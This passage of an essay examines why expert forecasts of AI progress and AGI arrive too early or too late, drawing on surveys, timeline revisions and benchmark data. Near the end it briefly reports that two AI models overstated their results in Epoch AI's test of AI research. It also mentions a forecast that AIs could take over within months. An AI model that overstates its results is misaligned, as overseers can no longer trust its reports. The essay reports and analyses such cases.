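The students took 64% longer than their best estimates, and fewer than half met even their worst-case dates. The true average delay was longer still, because the actual times exclude four students who hadn't finished two semesters later. Students who predicted a longer wait usually did take longer (the correlation was 0.77), so the estimates were useful for predicting the order in which students would finish, but not the dates.

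In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues found that students who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about their plans and seldom about how earlier work had gone. When the researchers had students connect their past experience with the new task, their optimistic bias disappeared. People who predicted when somebody else would finish overestimated how long the work would take. *Backward planning*, a later article, reports that psychologists have found the same optimistic bias in many kinds of personal, academic and professional work.

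The students knew how to write a thesis, but nobody can list all the steps to a breakthrough. This may partly explain why some historical forecasts were too early and others too late. The National Ignition Facility had a building, a schedule and a target date for ignition, and missed that date by ten years. Car companies had working prototypes and were also too optimistic. Bohr had no plan for releasing nuclear energy whose difficulty he could underestimate. If this explanation is right, specialists who have a plan will tend to give dates that are too early, and those who can't see how to proceed will sometimes give dates that are much too late.

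This pattern is rough and was found after the fact in a few cases. Coulom had one of the best Go programs and a method that was still improving, yet his predicted date was nine years too late. Laboratory leaders, who do have plans, have recently made predictions that were a little too early.

### Money and self-selection

Some overly early forecasts are deliberate. Buehler and colleagues point out that promoters of large government projects may knowingly give optimistic dates and costs to win approval. In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it in early 1963 for $7 million, but a smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Fusion researchers needed the same kind of approval for decades. This incentive mainly affects the dates people give their funders, so it explains Ed Moses's promise of fusion power better than it explains anonymous survey answers.

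Specialists also choose their field, and someone who thinks a technology is a century away is less likely to spend a career on it. Suppose students' estimates of the wait are spread evenly between 10 and 70 years, and only those who expect the technology within 40 years enter the field. The median estimate is 40 years among all the students but 25 among those who enter. The entrants are 15 years more optimistic than students as a whole before they have learned anything from working in the field.

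Whether self-selection makes specialists less accurate depends on how the technology turns out. Langley and Chanute chose to work on flight, and they were right to expect it. Fusion researchers in the 1950s also believed in their subject, but many of the dates they predicted for a power station passed without one. Either way, self-selection leaves fewer specialists who expect their own breakthrough later than outsiders do.

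### How far researchers thought their subfields had come

The economist Robin Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he describes returning to one of the field's conferences and asking himself how far AI had moved towards human-level ability since he left. He guessed 5 to 10% of the distance in about twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked other specialists he met the same question about their own subfields.

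If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes

20 ÷ f years,

which is 400 years for 5% and 200 years for 10%. The last column of this table subtracts the 20 years already past. The answers come from Hanson's article and from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

| Subfield | Specialist and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Acceleration | Further wait at that pace |
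|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | Not recorded | None |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | Not recorded | 80 years |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | In the last five years | 180 years |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None | 180 years |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None | 380 years |
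| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | In the last five years | 380 years |
| Grasping by robots | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Less than 1% | Yes | Over 1,980 years |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Less than 0.5% | Not recorded | Over 3,980 years |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. He asked about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because specialists might otherwise have redrawn its boundaries around whatever had gone well, which would be another selection effect.

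Progress in language was far faster than a constant pace would have implied. Within ten years of Cardie's answer and seven of Kautz's, machines could write a good school essay and translate as well as a fluent amateur. The idea that explanations people can understand are thousands of years away is also hard to defend in 2026. The estimates for robots have held up better, since AI researchers' forecasts for laundry and Lego were too early.

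With only about fifteen answers, a few slow subfields could have dominated the result. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that AI researchers who were asked directly for a date said thirty or forty years, which is hard to reconcile with 5% progress in twenty years. She suggested that people may have been inclined to agree with Hanson because he collected their answers in conversation. She also suggested that asking for a date, unlike asking about past progress, may invite the optimism of the planning fallacy, and that specialists might not count steady exponential growth as "acceleration".

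### The same question in a larger survey

The 2016 ESPAI survey put a similar question to machine-learning researchers. It asked them to think of three levels in their own area: where it was when they started, where it was now, and where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level ability at the area's tasks. They then said what fraction of the distance from the first level to the last the area had covered. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* turned each answer into a wait from 2020:

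wait = years in the area ÷ fraction covered − years in the area − 4

The formula subtracts the last 4 years because the survey took place in 2016. For someone who had worked for 5 years and seen 20% of the distance covered, it gives 5 ÷ 0.2 − 5 − 4 = 16 years.

| Time in the area | Respondents | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
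| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 years |

The figure for all respondents is a tenth of the 372 years that AI Impacts calculated from Hanson's answers. It matches the median date that researchers in the same survey gave when asked directly about human-level machine intelligence. The conflict that puzzled Grace therefore nearly disappears in a larger sample, although answers were less consistent when the survey asked for a date in other ways.

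Experience accounts for some of the difference from Hanson, who asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. It would be easy to read the table as evidence that long experience makes specialists pessimistic, but acceleration alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose an area's level doubles every five years and has now reached 10% of human level. It was at 5% five years ago and at about 0.6% twenty years ago. A newcomer who arrived five years ago has seen it cover

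(10 − 5) ÷ (100 − 5) ≈ 5.3%

of the distance, which implies another 90 years at that average pace. A veteran of twenty years has seen it cover about 9.4%, which implies another 192 years. Both have reported the history accurately. If the doubling continues, the true wait is under 17 years.

In the ESPAI sample, 67% of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, compared with four of the nine people who answered Hanson on this point. AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may also overrate the progress they have witnessed. The most experienced group in the survey had only eight people, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

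People who named a broad area such as "machine learning" implied a wait of 32 years, and those who named a narrow one such as robotics implied 44. That would fit the idea that specialists overlook progress outside their own specialty. But AI Impacts lists 69 people in one group and 70 in the other, a total of 139, while it says it used only 107. Either at least one of these counts is wrong or the groups overlap.

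### Constant pace or steady doubling

Growth by a constant percentage looks negligible for a long time. If a field has covered 5% of the distance and its level doubles every five years, it reaches 100% after

5 × log₂(100 ÷ 5) ≈ 22 years.

| Years from now | Constant pace of 5% in 20 years | Doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 6% | 10% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 20% |
| 15 | 9% | 40% |
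| 20 | 10% | 80% |
| 22 | 10.5% | Over 100% |

Both columns start from the same report of 5%, but constant yearly gains imply 380 more years, while doubling every five years implies 22. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal percentage gains. On that scale, the field had already come nearly half of the way in the twenty years before the report. The five-year doubling time is only an illustration, and if the level doubled every ten years, the wait would be about 43 years.

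A constant pace of progress is a strange assumption for AI, because the field's resources were growing exponentially. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty. Extending "business as usual" for another 380 years therefore assumes nineteen more thousandfold increases, a total factor of about 10⁵⁷, which is more computing power than anyone could ever build. Either progress per unit of computing would have to become absurdly small, or the constant pace would end long before then.

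Todd reports making this kind of mistake. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it passed that score a year early. He had misjudged how benchmark scores grow. He was also unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his early forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

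Recent results count strongly against a constant pace. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* combines many benchmarks in one index, whose best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures. One of the three is the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A straight line on that measure means exponential growth in the length of tasks, so the horizon was already growing exponentially before it sped up.

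These results don't show that progress will keep accelerating. Two straight lines predicted the three measures best, with progress moving to a faster pace around the time reasoning models arrived rather than speeding up every year. The pace may have changed again since. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but admitted that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

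Growth that looked slow explains why forecasters expected battery prices to fall later than they did. It may also explain Coulom's date for Go, since Go programs had been improving by about one grade a year. It doesn't explain the misjudgments about flight or fission, where nobody had past measurements to extrapolate from. Nobody can measure "5% of the way to human level" the way they can measure a battery's price, so the researchers' estimates of how far they had come could have been wrong whatever pace one assumes.

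### Forecasts by distance from the work

If specialists misjudge their own field, people who work on AI should give different answers from people who don't. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey in which several groups answered the same questions between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and those who completed it included 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

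Participants divided their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. Participants also forecast how fast the American economy would grow in that scenario. The "AI experts" in the table are the company employees and the policy researchers combined.

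| Group | Average chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Median growth forecast for 2045–2049 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 18.1% | 4.5% a year |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 5.3% a year |
| Economists | 14.0% | 3.5% a year |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 4.0% a year |

The public, who are furthest from the work, gave the highest probability of rapid progress, and the AI experts gave the next highest, so the estimates do not rise or fall steadily with distance from the work. The gaps between groups are also small compared with the disagreement within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 5% to 20%, and with samples of this size, the two-point gap between them and the economists could easily be due to chance. Combining company staff with policy researchers may also hide a difference between people who build AI and people who study it.

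Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, so those who did may be unusual. The scenarios closely resemble LEAP's, and respondents who expected progress slower than the "slow" scenario again had no way to say so. Even so, the results show no sign that AI specialists expect slower progress in the field than other people do.

The economists did expect less change than anyone else in the subject they know best. Even if AI progressed rapidly, they forecast economic growth of 3.5% a year, compared with the AI experts' 5.3%. In their written reasons they often mentioned electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Similar comparisons with past cases removed the bias in Buehler's students. The comparison would mislead the economists only if AI spreads through the economy much faster than those technologies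 did, and AI experts may be better able to judge whether it will.

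## AI researchers' dates for AGI, and whether to move them

AI researchers' forecasts for AGI range from 2027 to the twenty-second century. Researchers disagree about AI and about what "AGI" means, but even within the same survey, their dates differed by about seventy years depending on the question. Anyone who wants to move the experts' date earlier therefore has to specify which date they mean.

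### The dates and their definitions

AI Impacts has asked about human-level AI in every ESPAI survey. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others estimate when this will be true of every occupation, which it calls "full automation of labour". Both questions are about what is feasible, not what employers adopt.

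In spring 2026, LEAP's organisers defined AGI more narrowly, as a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system still qualifies if it costs up to five times as much as the professional.

The dates below come from Müller and Bostrom, Grace and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute.

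| Forecasters | Asked in | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–2013 | AI that can do most jobs as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050 |
| ESPAI | 2016 | Every task | 2061 |
| ESPAI | 2022 | Every task | 2060 |
| ESPAI | 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| ESPAI | 2016 | Every occupation | 2136 |
| ESPAI | 2022 | Every occupation | 2164 |
| ESPAI | 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
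| LEAP experts | 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | 2047, if before 2100 |

The condition in the last two rows matters. Panelists first estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median was 80%. They then gave a date on the assumption that this happens. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about

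0.8 × 50% = 40%.

To reach 50% overall, the conditional probability has to reach 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so that happens around 2057. (This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people.)

Other groups gave earlier dates. Grace and colleagues list a median of 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and a median on Metaculus that fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Forecasts from explicit models varied far more. A model that compares computing power with that of biological brains gave 2052, and one based on research insights gave a date after 3000.

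### How the wording changes the date

Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts and published the raw answers. The table shows the median answers to the survey's two types of question, fixed probabilities and fixed years.

| Event | Fixed probabilities: wait for a 50% chance | Fixed years: chance within a set time |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

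The typical researcher gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, 40 years, 70 years or some much longer time, depending on the question. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups can't explain gaps this large.

The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is also hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation too. At least one of the two dates must therefore be wrong by decades. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ. The people asked about occupations dated particular jobs first, which may have led them to give later dates for occupations. Another possible cause is that only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

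Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and gives them equal weight. He gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This is a compromise between contradictory answers, and he is only moderately confident that it is an improvement. His main reason for combining them is that people otherwise choose the date they like. Of the first 20 articles he found that cited the 2023 results, seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the much later date for occupations.

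The researchers also disagreed with one another. The middle half of their probabilities for automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Their mean estimate of the time until a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, because a few people expected very long waits.

Even so, researchers clearly expected HLMI sooner in 2023 than in 2022. In 2023 the fixed-years form gave a wait of 34 years, and the fixed-probabilities form gave 17. Both are shorter than the 37 years that the two forms together gave in 2022.

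### Forecasters who revised their dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has moved its dates in both directions. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate the same events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay them further.

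Kokotajlo had already moved his own dates later by then. The group now forecasts two milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
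|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the first move back to faster progress on METR's software tasks and to an impressive new model. By August they had a second method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It starts from u, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put u at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the value for an automated coder at 20. Getting there takes

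log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings,

or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

Nobody knows the starting value well. In a METR study, AI sped up developers by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a factor of about 4. A starting value of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and a value of 4 gives September 2027. The doubling time matters at least as much, since ten months instead of five would move Kokotajlo's date to early 2030. In August, his co-authors had later medians than his, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

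Then METR published a study of Anthropic on 5 November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many tests, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. The speed-up from AI alone is then

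1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even under their most aggressive model. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

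Their simple extrapolations broadly agree, running from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several use data about the same company, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Much also depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the speed-up. If the total speed-up were 1.5 and AI accounted for half of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.25. METR's own estimate of the total ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how hard the tests are, and METR removed some of the evidence for its explanation from the public version.

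Greenblatt (2025) also moved his dates, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but by August he judged that AI had advanced only somewhat faster than before. The doubling time of METR's time horizon had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days.

In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, LEAP's panelists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040. On a scale where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10, experts raised their average by 0.20, and superforecasters, who started lower, raised theirs by 0.39.

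In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar changes of mind, including that of Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

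Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. Even his median is 76 years earlier than the ESPAI date for automating every occupation. Different definitions of full automation may explain some of the difference, but people who debate AGI professionally may also be unusually inclined to expect it soon.

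The revisions don't show that anyone should now move their date even earlier. A forecaster who can predict which way she will next revise her date should revise it now. Kokotajlo moved his dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, as one would expect if he was responding to evidence that could have supported either change.

### The argument for moving survey dates earlier

People who think the surveys' dates are too late usually rely on some version of this argument:

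1. AI researchers' past forecasts of AI were too late.
2. AGI is similar enough to what they forecast that the same error applies.
3. The ingredients of AGI mostly exist, so AGI doesn't have to wait for a discovery nobody can foresee.

If researchers' forecasts for past AI tasks were too late, AGI is like those tasks, and researchers already have what they need to build it, then AGI will probably come sooner than the surveys indicate. A critic can accept the first premise and still doubt either of the others.

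### Were past AI forecasts too late?

AI experts underestimated recent progress, as Todd found, but the longer record is mixed. Researchers' 2016 forecasts were somewhere between well calibrated and moderately late, and older predictions of human-level AI, such as Simon's, were far too early.

Moving the researchers' dates earlier could also correct the same mistake twice. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. The researchers had just seen ChatGPT, and many had presumably concluded that they had been too pessimistic. An error measured on forecasts from 2016 may not apply to people who have since changed their minds.

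The reply is that forecasters often don't change their minds enough. In 2023 researchers moved their date for the Putnam competition earlier, but not far enough, and LEAP's experts gave forecasts in 2025, well after ChatGPT, that were too low for FrontierMath. This is good evidence that researchers were still underestimating progress in mathematics, but not in everything an AGI would have to do.

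### Benchmarks and jobs

HLMI requires machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task, so it arrives only when they reach that standard on the last one. If machines can do nine of ten kinds of work by 2030 and the tenth by 2050, HLMI arrives in 2050, even if progress on the first nine speeds up.

That matters because researchers predicted dates that were too late for language, code and mathematics but too early for laundry and Lego. If physical tasks are the last to be automated, the errors in forecasts for mathematics are weak evidence about when HLMI will arrive. They are more relevant to LEAP's AGI, which leaves out physical work, and most relevant to AI that does AI research.

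Office work also differs from a benchmark, where each problem has a clear goal and an answer that somebody can check. An employee often has to work out what the goal is and deal with the consequences for months. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, where they work.

| Answer | American public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
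| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| With AI, a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The staff may know better what the next models will do, but they work at a company that sells AI, and many probably do jobs that AI is unusually good at, such as programming. Each group could be right about its own work, in which case neither answer would be a good guide to jobs in general.

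Believers in early AGI reply that AI doesn't have to master each job separately. If it can automate AI research, the faster research could supply whatever is missing. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median estimates were about an even chance that the argument for such a feedback loop is broadly correct, but only a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI. Anyone who moves the experts' dates earlier because of the feedback loop is therefore relying on an idea that many of those experts had considered and doubted.

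### Missing ideas

In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Because the respondents know the methods, this is direct evidence against the claim that the ingredients mostly exist. But AI companies also change their approaches, so someone could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI by 2030.

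Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing the risk from AI, debated this with Abram Demski, another researcher in the field, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski gave about a 50% chance of AI that rapidly improves itself by 2029. Benson-Tilsen thinks that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search, and that researchers have only a few of them. He accepts that AI keeps learning new tasks, but questions the assumption that it will soon do truly novel ones. He also argues that AI learns differently from a person. A child forms the idea of a chair largely without help and then attaches the word to it, whereas a language model starts from the words.

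Demski first argued that language models had gone from primary-school to postgraduate level in about six years, so it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped near human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument in its simple form, but thought that newer training methods raise the ceiling:

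| Training method | Where the ceiling comes from |
|---|---|
| Predicting human text | What people can write in large quantities |
| Learning from human ratings | How well people can tell good answers from bad ones |
| Learning from answers a computer can check | How well the skill carries over to problems that are hard to check |

Companies had made two such changes in four years, and Demski saw no reason to expect them to stop.

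A member of the audience compared the exchange to whack-a-mole, because Demski could suggest a remedy for each weakness his opponent named, but there would always be weaknesses that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that AI developers can keep trying after failures, and that they don't have to fix everything themselves if AI becomes good enough to take over the work. This is a good reply to the claim that AGI is impossible with current methods, but a weaker one about dates, because retries take time and nobody knows how many will be needed.

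Some of the evidence in that debate is now out of date. Demski agreed that language models did badly on novel tasks, and said that their proofs of new theorems usually had a basic logical error hidden in them. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 show that this weakness was not fundamental. They aren't a complete answer to Benson-Tilsen, because a model could prove a famous theorem by combining known techniques without forming any new concept. Demski also pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. Researchers have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with such models by making some changes to the design and training on the same data repeatedly. That weakens the objection that current methods need far more data than people do, but GPT-2 is a long way from AGI.

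In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models can invent a training method. Two models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to look for a method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' reports overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the method, so their results don't show how inventive they are.

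This is the best single piece of evidence that AI still lacks something it needs to do AI research. But the test is only one problem, and probably a hard one, since most human researchers would not have invented the method either. AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas, which may be what METR observed at Anthropic. That would explain how AI could fail Epoch AI's test and still greatly speed up progress. A superhuman AI researcher would have to supply the ideas too, because a company that relied on AI alone would have nobody else to do it.

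### Multiplying the wait by past errors

Suppose the argument succeeds, and past errors carry over to AGI. The obvious correction is to multiply the 24 years that researchers expected in 2023 by the ratio of the actual wait to the forecast wait on earlier tasks:

corrected wait = 24 × actual wait ÷ forecast wait

Researchers expected the Putnam competition to take 34 years, and it took nine. Scaling the 24-year forecast for HLMI by the same ratio gives 24 × 9 ÷ 34 ≈ 6 years, which would put HLMI in 2029. The same correction based on other tasks gives different dates.

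| Task | Year asked | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Corrected HLMI date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a machine-learning paper | 2023 | 19 years | 2 years, disputed | 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2023 | 27 years | 3 years | 2026 |
| Match the best Putnam students | 2016 | 34 years | 9 years | 2029 |
| Play all Atari games | 2016 | 9 years | 4 years | 2034 |
| Write simple Python | 2016 | 8 years | 5 years | 2038 |
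| Write a history essay | 2016 | 10 years | 7 years | 2040 |
| Win at poker | 2016 | 4 years | 3 years | 2041 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 8 years | 7 years | 2044 |
| Fold laundry | 2016 | 6 years | Over 6 years | After 2047 |

The dates run from 2026, this year, to some time after 2047, and nothing in the survey indicates which task is most like HLMI. The two tasks that give 2026 are about research, which many people would consider the closest match, but the year is nearly over and machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people.

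The largest corrections are also biased because they score only events that have happened. A 34-year forecast for something that happens within ten years will always look much too late, even if researchers were well calibrated. Short forecasts have had time to turn out early or late, and their ratios are much closer to 1. Levermore's 2023 test, which included the tasks that machines could not yet do, did not support shortening the waits.

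Researchers expected occupations to take 93 years. The Putnam ratio reduces this to 25 years and gives 2048, a year later than the uncorrected date for tasks. Choosing between the two questions therefore changes the date about as much as applying one of the largest corrections in the table, and no single correction factor is justified.

### Using newer evidence

Ignoring the dates isn't a solution either. Grace points out in AI Impacts' FAQ that policy decisions are implicit bets on the future, so they always rely on somebody's guess. She recommends treating the survey results as rough estimates.

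A forecaster can improve on a rough estimate by asking how likely each new piece of evidence would be under different assumptions. Suppose she gives equal weight to two possibilities. Either improved versions of existing methods are enough, with a 60% chance of AGI by 2035, or AGI needs a major new idea, with a 10% chance. Overall, her chance of AGI by 2035 is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

She then decides that the mathematics results of 2026 were three times as likely if existing methods are enough, and that the failures in Epoch AI's test were twice as likely if they aren't. The odds in favour of existing methods become 3 to 2, so their weight rises from 50% to 60%, and her chance of AGI by 2035 rises to

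0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%.

If she had thought the mathematics results ten times as likely, she would have ended at about 52%. The numbers are invented, but someone who disagrees can say which one is wrong. That is much harder to do with a factor taken from poker or the Putnam.

AI Impacts' respondents gave a date of 2047 in October 2023, and LEAP's experts gave 2050 in the spring of 2026. Neither group had seen the mathematical results of that summer and autumn or METR's report on Anthropic. This evidence is a reason to move the survey dates earlier even if the forecasters were not biased.
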